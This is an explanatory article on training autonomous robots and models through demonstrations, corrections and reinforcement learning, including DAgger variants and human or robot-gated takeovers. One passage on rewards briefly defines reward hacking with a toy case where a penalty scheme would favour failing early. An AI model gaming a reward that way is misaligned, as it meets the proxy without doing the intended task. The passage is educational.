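# Learning by Doing in Autonomous Systems: Combining Expert Teaching with a System's Own Experience

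## Two ways for a machine to learn a task

An autonomous system observes its surroundings and acts in them without a person directing each move. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) contrast such systems with ordinary factory automation, where engineers arrange the workplace so that the machine encounters nothing unexpected. A self-driving car and a language model working through a long task on a computer both encounter unexpected situations, and nobody can write down in advance what to do in every case. Engineers therefore train a neural network to select the actions, which requires training data.

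People who already do the task well can supply some of the training data, and the system's own attempts can supply the rest once some are good enough to keep. In economics, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) used the phrase "learning by doing" for productivity gains that come from production itself. Similarly, a "self-learning network" is a neural network that keeps training on data its own actions produce. The "self" refers only to where the data comes from. People may still grade every attempt and put the objects back on the table afterwards, and they have usually trained the first version by hand.

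### A robot that packs a phone

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a paper on training one shared network with data from as many as 96 robots, describes a task concrete enough to carry the vocabulary. A robot with two arms must fill a phone box and close it, in ten steps:

1. Take a phone case from a stack and set it down beside the box.
2. Lay a manual on the case.
3. Put a charging cable in its compartment.
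4. Pick up the charging adapter with the left arm.
5. Pass the adapter to the right gripper in mid-air.
6. Stand the adapter in its compartment and tip it into place.
7. Lift the case and manual together into the box.
8. Push the phone from the lid into the box.
9. Fetch the lid and set it on the box at an angle.
10. Press the lid shut.

The whole job takes two to three minutes. An attempt fails if the robot does the steps out of order, makes no progress for more than eight seconds, or closes its gripper on nothing three times in a row.

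The *policy* is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. The robot observes pictures from one camera on its head and two on its wrists, and the positions of its joints and grippers. Each action has seven joint commands for each arm and one command for each gripper, 16 numbers in all, and the robot carries out 30 actions a second. The policy is a *vision-language-action model*, a network first trained on images and text, which takes an instruction ("Pack the phone.") and outputs movements. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish, successful or not.

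An expert can help this robot in several ways. In a *demonstration*, an operator steers the arms remotely through the whole job while the computer records observations and actions. In a *correction*, the operator watches the policy at work, takes over when something goes wrong, and hands control back afterward. The operator can also just mark the attempt as a pass or fail at the end. These kinds of help differ in how much work the operator does and in whether the operator or the policy created the situation.

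| Kind of help | Who brought about the situation | Who chose the action | What the operator supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Operator | Operator | An action for every frame |
| Correction | Policy | Operator | Actions for the stretch under manual control |
| Verdict | Policy | Policy | Pass or fail, once per episode |

Experts cannot teach a robot everything in advance. A skilled operator seldom drops the adapter during the hand-over, so the demonstrations contain few pictures of an adapter lying on the table, and even fewer of how to recover. Which of the ten steps a robot fails at depends on its policy, and can also depend on the individual machine, since two robots of the same model differ slightly in hardware and calibration. These mistakes appear in the robot's *own experience*, meaning the record of its episodes and their outcomes.

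A system's own experience can also reveal faster ways of working. Operators hesitate, particularly just after they take over the controls, and a policy that copies their movements also copies the pauses. The policy's own episodes vary in length. If packing the box takes two minutes in one episode and three in another, comparing them can identify the movements that saved time, even though no person had worked out the faster way.

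### Reward, return and advantage

To learn from its own episodes, the system needs a number that separates good ones from bad ones. This number is called the *reward*, and the system is trained to increase it. *Learning from Fleet Experience* compares its own method with two reinforcement learning methods that score the same task differently. One gives a reward of 1 when the episode ends in success and 0 at all other times. This is called a *sparse reward* because thousands of frames pass without any signal before the episode ends. The other gives −1 for every frame, 0 for a successful finish and a large negative number for a failed one, so a quick success scores higher than a slow one.

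What matters at any moment is the reward still to come, added up. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes this sum, the *return*, as

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

For the packing robot, $t$ is the current frame and $R_{t+1}$ is the reward one frame later. The sum runs to the last frame of the episode. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later reward counts compared with an immediate one.

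With the 1-or-0 reward and $\gamma = 1$, every frame of a successful episode has a return of 1 and every frame of a failed one has a return of 0, regardless of speed. A lower $\gamma$ favours speed, but if it is too low, the opening steps of a task this long get practically no signal. A reward 4,500 frames (two and a half minutes) away shrinks to about $2 \times 10^{-20}$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ per frame, but keeps about 0.64 of its size with $\gamma = 0.9999$.

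Without the extra penalty for failure, the −1 reward would push the policy towards failing early. A two-minute success loses about 3,600 points, while a robot that drops the cable and fails after 20 seconds loses only 600. Favouring the early failure would be a small case of *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The risk exists because every reward is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the result that people want. Even the operator's verdict is a proxy for whether the customer will find everything in the box.

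A return describes one episode, luck included. The *value function* is a prediction of the return, averaged over everything that might happen next. It comes in two forms:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s, A_t = a]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, for instance "adapter in the left gripper, right gripper open and waiting", $a$ is an action, and $\pi$ is the policy that selects the actions from there on. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over all the ways the episode could continue under that policy. With the 1-or-0 reward and $\gamma = 1$, $v_\pi(s)$ is the robot's chance of finishing the job from situation $s$, and $q_\pi(s,a)$ is its chance if it first takes action $a$.

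The *advantage* is the difference between them:

$$A_\pi(s,a) = q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)$$

Suppose that at the hand-over the policy takes a firm grip 75% of the time and a loose grip otherwise. The firm grip leads to a closed box 90% of the time, and the loose grip 50%. The value of the situation is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the firm grip has an advantage of +0.1 and the loose grip has an advantage of −0.3. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely. Many of its methods use the advantage to do this, and here they would make the firm grip more likely and the loose grip less likely.

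In practice nobody knows these figures, so they have to be estimated during training. The crudest estimate is the episode's actual return minus the predicted value. If the robot grips the adapter firmly but fails with the lid a minute later, the return is 0 and the firm grip gets an undeserved score of −0.8. Such errors average out over many episodes, but running that many on a real robot takes a long time. A trained value function can reduce the number needed. If the predicted chance of success falls from 0.8 before the hand-over to 0.1 one second later, with the adapter on the table, the failure can be traced to that second, which a pass-or-fail verdict alone would not allow. However, the method is only as good as the predictions, which the network has to learn from the same episodes.

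The subscript $\pi$ shows that values depend on the policy. A situation that is nearly hopeless for a poor policy may be routine for a better one. The field therefore distinguishes *on-policy* data, which come from the policy now in training, from *off-policy* data, which come from a person, another policy or an older version. Episodes a robot recorded last week are off-policy if its policy has changed since. Corrections are a mix of the two, since the policy reached the situation but the operator chose the action. Off-policy data are easy to reuse, but they record what happened when a person or a different policy was acting.

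### The right action and the score

Santana describes two forms of expert feedback. The expert can evaluate what the machine does or demonstrate how to do the task. Each form leads to a different kind of training.

*Supervised learning* requires examples that show the right action. For each frame of a demonstration, training compares the policy's output with the recorded action and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. When the recorded actions are an expert's, this is called *behavioural cloning*. Language model developers use much the same method, called *supervised fine-tuning*, when they train a pretrained model further on expert-written answers.

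Reinforcement learning needs only a score, which is much easier to provide than a demonstration. A person who could never steer two robot arms through a hand-over can still see whether the box is shut. But a low score doesn't show what would have been better. Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, concludes that such a learner has to actively try alternatives and compare their scores, a search that supervised learning does not involve.

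The two also differ enormously in how much feedback an episode brings. A demonstration of two and a half minutes contains 4,500 actions of 16 numbers each, or 72,000 target numbers. (Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the useful information is far smaller than the count suggests.) The verdict on an attempt of the same length is one pass or fail. If the attempt succeeds with probability $p$, information theory puts the average content of that verdict at

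$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit when success and failure are equally likely. At a success rate of 1% it is about 0.08 bits, because the verdict is nearly always the expected one. In the packing set-up each robot delivers a graded episode about every four minutes, so one robot yields at most some 15 bits of verdict an hour.

Language models show the same gap. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a software library for training language models, estimates that common reinforcement learning methods yield roughly one bit of information per episode. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) contrasts this with training on text, where every token (a word or piece of a word) provides its own error signal. A reinforcement learning episode may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens before the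 model receives its single score.

According to the essay's title, the method works anyway, so bits per episode cannot be the only thing that matters. Part of the reason is probably that demonstrations and verdicts carry different information. Most of a demonstration covers movements that a half-trained policy already makes correctly, whereas a verdict, though it contains few bits, is about what this policy did.

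A policy that only copies tends to level off near the skill of the people it copies. On a long task it often stays below them, because small errors lead it into situations that the recordings do not cover. Reinforcement learning can in principle surpass the expert, but it can only strengthen what the policy already does occasionally. If a thousand attempts all leave the box open, the 1-or-0 reward is zero every time and gives no basis for preferring one action to another. When rewards do come, the policy improves at whatever earns them, so the quality of the reward limits how well it can learn the task. Developers often also penalise the new policy for drifting far from an earlier one, the *reference policy*, so that a run of lucky scores does not erase what it learned from the demonstrations.

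The two ways can overlap. A score can select the examples for supervised learning, so that the policy learns to copy only the actions from episodes that passed. *Learning from Fleet Experience* builds its main method on this idea. The robots generate the actions and a person supplies only the pass-or-fail verdicts and the resets, but the update is plain imitation.

Because of these limits, engineers usually start with copying, which gets the policy to the point where some attempts succeed. They then correct it in the situations it gets itself into, and finally have it practice for a reward, with special measures where success is rare. The packing robot learned from demonstrations and then corrections before it trained on its own episodes. The team also has to decide how much to teach and how much to leave to practice, and to look for feedback that is wrong by chance or that the system could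 exploit. Once the system is in daily use, records of its work can serve as training data, and each new version has to pass a test against the old one before replacing it.

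## Copying recorded expert behaviour

In behavioural cloning, each frame of a demonstration gives one training pair, an observation $o$ and the operator's action $a$. The training software pools the $N$ pairs from all the episodes and shuffles them, which discards the order of the frames. It then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of the policy $\pi_\theta$ to bring the policy's outputs close to the recorded actions. After training, the policy controls the robot without the operator. It outputs an action for the current observation, the robot moves, and the cameras capture the next observation.

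The *loss* is the measure of closeness that training reduces. For joint commands and other continuous quantities, developers commonly use the mean squared error:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and there the usual choice is the log loss, which is small when the policy gives the recorded actions a high probability:

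$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

If half the drivers steer left around a tree and half steer right, the output with the smallest squared error is the average, which is straight at the tree. To avoid this averaging, many robot developers use a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into an action, so it can steer left on one run and right on the next.

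Both formulas score each frame separately, using only observations recorded while the expert was in control. Once the policy is running, its own actions determine what it observes.

### A van that learned in five minutes

Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem in the 1980s with ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. As he described in the paper *ALVINN*, presented in 1988, he trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images rather than on a human's driving. It then drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. He was already considering training it on a human driver, but he foresaw that a network trained only on accurate driving would have no examples of how to get back to the centre of the road after a mistake.

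Pomerleau's next version did learn from a driver. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drove for about five minutes at 4 miles per hour while the network trained on the camera images and the person's steering. The network had only 960 inputs (one per pixel), five hidden units and 30 outputs for steering directions.

The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the software created the missing views of the road from a van that had drifted. It made 14 new images from each camera image by shifting and rotating the original by up to 1.25 metres and 6 degrees. For each new image, it computed the steering that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for.

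A long straight stretch late in training could also make the network lose its ability to take curves. Pomerleau's software therefore kept a buffer of 200 images. New images replaced old ones with a similar steering direction. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour on a dirt track, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, for up to half a mile at a time.

### How small errors build up

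Suppose that a policy picks a wrong action with probability $e$ at each step of an episode of $T$ steps. If the system is back on course by the next step, each slip costs one bad step and the expected total is $eT$. If it never gets back, every step from the first slip onwards is bad. Step $t$ is then good only if the first $t$ actions were all right, which has probability $(1-e)^t$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{bad steps}] = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(1 - (1-e)^t\right) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} et = \frac{eT(T+1)}{2} \approx \frac{eT^2}{2}$$

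The approximation is good when $eT$ is well below 1. With $e = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the system that recovers averages 0.1 bad steps and the one that doesn't averages about 5.

| Steps in the episode | Bad steps if it recovers at once | Bad steps if it never recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 |
| 4,500 | 4.5 | 3,512 |

The last row has as many steps as the phone-packing job has frames. If one action in a thousand were wrong and the robot could not recover, it would spend more than three quarters of the job off course.

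Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the guarantee for plain copying worsens with the square of the episode length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of an episode, each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\epsilon$ is the copy's error rate in the situations the expert encountered. In the example with 100 steps, the bound allows 10 extra bad steps, twice the estimate above. The bound is larger because $\epsilon$ is an average over the episode, so all the errors could fall on the first step, which would then go wrong with probability 0.1 and ruin all 100 steps.

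The extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ only if two conditions hold. First, one wrong action must add at most a small amount $u$ to the total cost, however many steps remain, which is true when the expert could recover from it within a few steps. Second, the error rate must be low in the situations the *learner* gets itself into. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most $uT\epsilon$. The first condition depends on the task. Plain copying does not ensure the second, since a policy that is wrong on 0.1% of the recorded frames may be wrong every time the adapter is lying on the table. DAgger, the best-known method of correction, addresses this by having the expert show what to do in the situations the learner reaches.

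### Long episodes and continuous actions

The quadratic bound keeps the error rate fixed while the episode gets longer. But longer demonstrations also contain more frames to learn from. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, took this into account for training with the log loss. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

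$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ is the expected total reward, $\hat\pi$ is the copy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training can choose from, and $R$ is the maximum reward per episode. The formula does not include the episode length. With a reward of 0 or 1, a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee a success rate within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the episode has 100 steps or 4,500.

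The proof compares whole episodes. The copy and the expert face the same situations until the copy first departs from the expert, so the chance of a departure during the episode is the same whichever is in control. Even if a departure ruins the whole episode, the expected loss is at most $R$ times that chance, and minimising the log loss keeps the chance small.

The result requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates. For the length to drop out completely, the network must also use the same parameters at every step and the total reward must stay bounded. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = T$ and the gap grows in proportion to the length. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$ in the worst case. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beam Rider, and the copy's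 shortfall did not grow with episode length in either. The experts in these tests were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which a network can probably match more easily than it can match a person.

Text generation fits this theory fairly well because a token either matches the expert's or doesn't. But a robot's joint command can take any value in a range, and no copy matches the expert's value exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with episode length. An error that grows by 5% a step is about 130 times as large after 100 steps. This can happen even when the expert is smooth and consistent and disturbances in the system die out on their own, provided the copy is also smooth and deterministic.

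The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations alone. Each expert's control policy stabilises its own system but destabilises the other. Doing nothing would keep either system stable, but then the learner would not be imitating the expert.

In a simulation of such a system, a policy trained with squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy drifted less, and *action chunking*, in which the policy executes four or eight actions between observations, reduced the drift further. Both techniques fall outside the theorem's conditions. However, sending no commands led to smaller final errors than any of the trained policies.

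Simchowitz and colleagues also found that plain cloning is safe when the expert's recordings cover a wide enough range of situations around the usual path. If the system is unstable, in the worst case no method that learns only from watching the expert can avoid exponential growth in error. These theorems show that hard systems exist, but many real robot tasks are probably easier.

### Cues that accompany the action

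Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The van drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. When he examined the hidden units, he found only weak detectors for the road itself. The network had been steering mainly by the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, gave the problem its name. In causal confusion, the copy picks up a cue that accompanies the expert's action but does not cause it. Their example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, which predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network ignores the pedestrian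 in front of it. The same network with the dashboard covered drives well.

The usual check in supervised learning, a test on recordings held back from training, doesn't catch this, because the held-back recordings contain the same cue. de Haan and colleagues demonstrated it by adding the previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong the policy with the extra information predicted the held-back actions better and scored lower when it played. They also reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained with driving policies in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*:

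| | With the car's past positions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Policies easily learn to rely on the previous action because experts seldom change what they are doing from one frame to the next. At 30 actions a second, a policy that repeats its last action is nearly right on almost every frame, but it fails on the few where the action has to change. In driving, one result is the *inertia problem*, in which the car stops, at a red light for instance, and never moves again, because in the recordings a stationary car was usually still stationary a moment later. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that this ended a larger share of episodes as training data increased, so more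 recordings of the same kind evidently don't fix causal confusion.

Hiding the cue works only if no other input carries the same information. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a drone policy copied its last velocity command, and when the developers withheld the command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a milder remedy for driving, which removes the record of past motion from half of the training examples so that the network must learn to drive without it. Pomerleau did something similar in 1988 with ALVINN, which had an input indicating whether the road had been lighter than its surroundings in the previous image. He fed this input random values early in training so that the network would not just copy the previous value.

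De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs. They then ran it with different subsets and either kept those that earned the most reward or asked an expert about the situations where the subsets disagreed most. This did significantly better than randomly dropping inputs, but it requires trial runs or an expert who can answer questions, so it no longer learns from recordings alone.

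### Choosing the demonstrations

Large robot models have the same weakness. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model, on two sets of recordings. One set paired camera position A with instruction C, and the other paired position B with instruction D. When they gave the robot instruction D with the camera in position A, it carried out C, because the model had learned to link the movement to the camera position instead of the instruction.

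They trace the problem to how developers assemble the data. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection of robot recordings, has more than a million episodes, but it consists of many separate sets, each filmed in a few scenes with little overlap between them. The background therefore reveals which set a frame comes from, and with it which tasks are likely. For two sets of equal size that share neither tasks nor backgrounds, the strength of this false link, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

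$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ adds up the variety, in bits, of the tasks and of the backgrounds within each set. If each set has one task and one background, $C = 0$ and the link is perfect. With eight equally common tasks and eight backgrounds per set, $C = 12$ and the link weakens to 0.25. Variety within separate sets never brings it to zero, but overlap can. If both sets contain the same tasks and backgrounds in every combination, the background no longer predicts the task.

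An operator with time for 200 recordings should probably move the camera and swap the background objects between them, without tying any arrangement to a particular task. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a cup that always stands next to a bowl during training, so the robot may find the cup by looking for the bowl. If the recordings already exist, carefully chosen image edits can add variety within each set and make the sets more alike. Xing and colleagues found that such edits reduced the problem in simulation and on a real robot.

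Demonstrations from several operators are more varied, but learning from them is like learning from one expert who acts partly at random. In the theory of Foster and colleagues, halving the error takes twice as many demonstrations with a consistent expert, but can take four times as many with a random one. The extra error depends on the squared advantages of the expert's actions. If two ways of gripping the adapter work equally well, both have zero advantage and the disagreement adds nothing to this extra error, which comes only from differences in quality.

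Recordings of mixed quality also directly lower the copy's success rate. In the hand-over example, the mix of firm and loose grips led to a closed box 80% of the time. If all the loose grips came from one of four operators, leaving out that operator's recordings would raise a perfect copy's success rate to 90%. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes methods that adjust each expert's influence on training according to how reliable the recordings appear. Dropping a weak operator entirely can remove useful examples, because the person who fumbles the adapter most often may also have recorded most of the examples of picking it up again.

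Copied policies fail when the recordings lack recoveries from mistakes, so recoveries are worth recording deliberately. An operator can start some recordings from a bad position, such as with the adapter already on the table. If the operator instead drops the adapter on purpose while recording, someone has to cut the frames that show the drop, or the policy will learn to drop it too. Pomerleau avoided this problem by using shifted images, so nobody had to drive badly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) treats wider-ranging data collection as one of two remedies for growing errors in continuous control.

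### How good a copy can get

Copying can at best match the average result of the recorded behaviour, with each way of acting counted as often as it appears in the data. More demonstrations of the same kind reduce copying errors but don't raise this limit. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation is not, in general, meant to produce better solutions than the expert's.

A policy that copies its teachers can still outperform them if their mistakes are random. Suppose a task has ten steps, and an operator fails each one 5% of the time and can't retry. The operator then succeeds in about 60% of attempts ($0.95^{10}$). A policy that learns to always take the most common action at each step could succeed every time. But if most of the operators share a bad habit, the policy will copy it, because it is the most common action. A policy can also outperform every individual teacher if one operator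 is best at the hand-over and another at the lid, and the developers keep only the better operator's recordings of each step.

A system that copies an expert can outperform it without making better decisions. When the expert is a slow planning program, a trained network can reproduce its choices faster and on larger problems than the program could handle. ALVINN drove a van at up to five times the speed used in its training, though it controlled only the steering. The van's hydraulic drive limited the speed to 20 miles per hour.

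## Correcting the system on its own mistakes

A copied policy fails in situations that its own errors bring about, and the expert's recordings contain few of those. DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", collects the expert's actions for exactly these situations. Ross and colleagues set it out as a loop:

1. Record demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Let the policy run for some episodes, mistakes included.
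3. Have the expert name the right action for every situation the policy reached.
4. Add these pairs of situation and action to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

At the end, developers keep the policy that does best in validation. The expert's answers in step 3 don't have to control the system. For example, if the policy has driven a car to the edge of the road, the expert's label is "hard left", even if the car then goes off the road. Early policies can spend much of an episode in situations that a better policy would never reach. The algorithm therefore has an option to let the expert pick the action with probability $\beta$ at each step, where $\beta$ shrinks from round to round.

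### Back to linear growth

For the bound on the extra cost to grow linearly with the episode length $T$ instead of quadratically, the policy needs a low error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. DAgger is a method for finding such a policy.

Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the loss of a policy $\pi$ in the situations that round $i$'s policy reached. Each new policy is the one that would have done best over all the rounds so far. For suitable losses, this rule has a property called *no regret*:

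$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) \le \epsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

The left side is the average loss of the $N$ policies, each in its own situations. On the right, $\epsilon_N$ is the loss of the best single policy anyone could have chosen with hindsight, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. At least one policy in the sequence must do as well as the average, so at least one has an error rate close to $\epsilon_N$ in the situations it creates. Ross and colleagues conclude that for this policy

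$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with $T$. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 and $u = 3$, the middle term is 0.3 bad steps. The corresponding term for plain copying is 10.

The expert must be able to label any situation, including ones that no expert would get into. Mistakes must also be recoverable. If the adapter rolls off the table and out of reach, one wrong action ruins the rest of the episode, so $u$ is as large as $T$ and the growth is quadratic again. Finally, some policy must be able to match the expert on all the collected data, which fails if the expert can see something the cameras can't.

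The proof also assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks don't have, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. For the 4,500 frames of the phone-packing job, that would mean thousands of rounds, though in practice a few are often enough. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that the guarantee holds for any no-regret procedure, including gradient updates on each new batch, so developers don't need to retrain from scratch each time.

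### A kart, a plumber and a page of handwriting

The original experiments used very simple policies. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear policy steered a kart around a track floating in space. Each round of training used one lap of about 1,000 labelled images. Cloning more of the human expert's laps didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. An earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switches at random between policies from different rounds, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

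In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no example of standing right up against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger's policy learned to get free and covered 2,980 units of distance per stage, out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300. Letting the planner choose some of the actions in early rounds raised this to 3,030, probably because fewer of the images then showed Mario stuck in the same spot.

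In the last test, a policy read handwritten words letter by letter and could use its previous guess as an input. A policy that ignored the previous letter got 82% of letters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and training with the policy's own guesses, including its errors, raised it to 85.5%.

### Why people need the controls

The Mario planner could label thousands of frames without tiring. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains why human experts label worse when they aren't driving. People steer by watching the effect of what they just did. In DAgger's simplest form, the expert's steering has no effect on the car. With mixing, the car carries out either the expert's action or the system's, chosen at random at every step with weighted odds, so the wheel seems to respond late and the driver may overcorrect. Pilots who overcorrect in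 this way can make an aircraft swing back and forth.

Labelling afterwards has other drawbacks. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier drone project in which the expert labelled each flight from slowed-down video. Such labels make it hard to tell whether the expert meant a slight adjustment or a sharp turn, and nobody could step in during the flight to prevent a crash.

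Kelly and colleagues propose *human-gated* DAgger, in which the labels come only from corrections. The expert takes over completely when the policy puts the car in danger and keeps control until the car is safe again.

Kelly and colleagues tested their human-gated method on a car weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 expert actions and then collected about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, ordinary DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the policy's share of control grew. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent lag had spoiled the labels. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision, DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and the human-gated policy did neither. These results are weak evidence because the test used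 only five obstacle layouts.

Goecks and colleagues trained a simulated drone to land on a small platform, first with demonstrations and then with takeovers. It landed more reliably than a drone trained on the same amount of demonstrations alone, and it needed 32% less data on average.

Part of DAgger's theory does not apply to human gating, because its proof requires a label for every situation and the expert labels only those alarming enough to make them take over. The expert may also react late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) models a person who tolerates errors until they add up past a threshold, so the correction begins when the mistake is already under way. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) tries to prevent this delay by showing the operator a preview of the robot's next movement in the real workspace.

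Even a prompt takeover contains poor actions. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot as it trained on three tasks. They tended to step in when progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, as judged by a reference value function for each task. This is a reason to treat a correction as a hint about the right direction rather than an exact target.

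### Who decides when to step in

Human gating requires someone to watch the robot constantly, even during long stretches when nothing goes wrong. In *robot-gated* methods, the system instead requests help when a measure of uncertainty passes a threshold.

One way to detect unfamiliar situations is to train several copies of the policy on different random samples of the data and measure how much their chosen actions differ, since they differ more in unfamiliar situations. Kelly and colleagues recorded this disagreement whenever their expert took over, and used those values to set a threshold. A simulated car that started in a situation above the threshold had about 12 times as many collisions per metre as one that started below it.

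Disagreement can miss situations that are familiar but still difficult, such as fitting a ring over a peg. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore add an estimate of risk, which is 1 minus the policy's predicted (and discounted) chance of finishing the task. In their tests the robot asked for help when either number was in the top 1% of those it had encountered. It took control back once its own action was close to the person's and its risk was below the median. They also give a formula for the burden on the person:

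$$B = C\,(L + I)$$

$C$ is the number of takeovers, $I$ is the number of actions the person performs in each, and $L$ is the time lost in switching over and back, measured in steps.

Ten people then each supervised three simulated robots for 350 steps with each of four methods. With the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. With human gating, they had to watch all three robots, which left no time for the game. SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger are older methods in which a robot asks for help when its action is predicted to differ strongly from the person's.

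| Method | Who decides | Takeovers | Human actions | Tasks completed | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | Person | 10.6 | 198.0 | 5.1 | none (no game) |
| SafeDAgger | System | 22.1 | 234.1 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | System | 10.0 | 219.5 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | System | 7.9 | 179.4 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

If each switch adds ten steps, the burden is about 258 steps for ThriftyDAgger, 304 for human gating and 455 for SafeDAgger. The figure for human gating excludes the rest of the participants' time, all of which they spent watching the system.

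SafeDAgger's results show that a poor rule for when to ask for help is worse than letting a person judge when to step in. In a test with one robot, its final policy succeeded on its own in 24 of 100 attempts, the same as plain cloning. Human gating reached 57 and ThriftyDAgger 73. However, ThriftyDAgger used 43.6 human actions per successful training episode, compared with 20.3 for human gating, so part of its lead may come from having more corrections to learn from.

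According to the survey *No Free Checker* (2026), a robot-gated system has to ask for help early enough to prevent failure but seldom enough to save effort. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) reports that many methods require developers to set thresholds for each task or fix the rate of takeovers in advance. Methods that ask for help when copies of the policy disagree also fail if every copy has learned the same false cue. For example, if all the copies have learned that a stationary car stays stationary, they will agree to stay stopped at a green light, and none will ask for help. An estimate of risk might catch this if the data include enough such failures.

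Operators often keep control after the robot has recovered, so they record situations that the policy already handles. *AutoIntervene* (2026) returns control to the policy automatically once the situation and the policy's action resemble the demonstrations again. Across seven tasks, this gave a higher average success rate than either manual switching or recording more full demonstrations, and it took about 74% less recording time than the full demonstrations.

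### What to keep from a takeover

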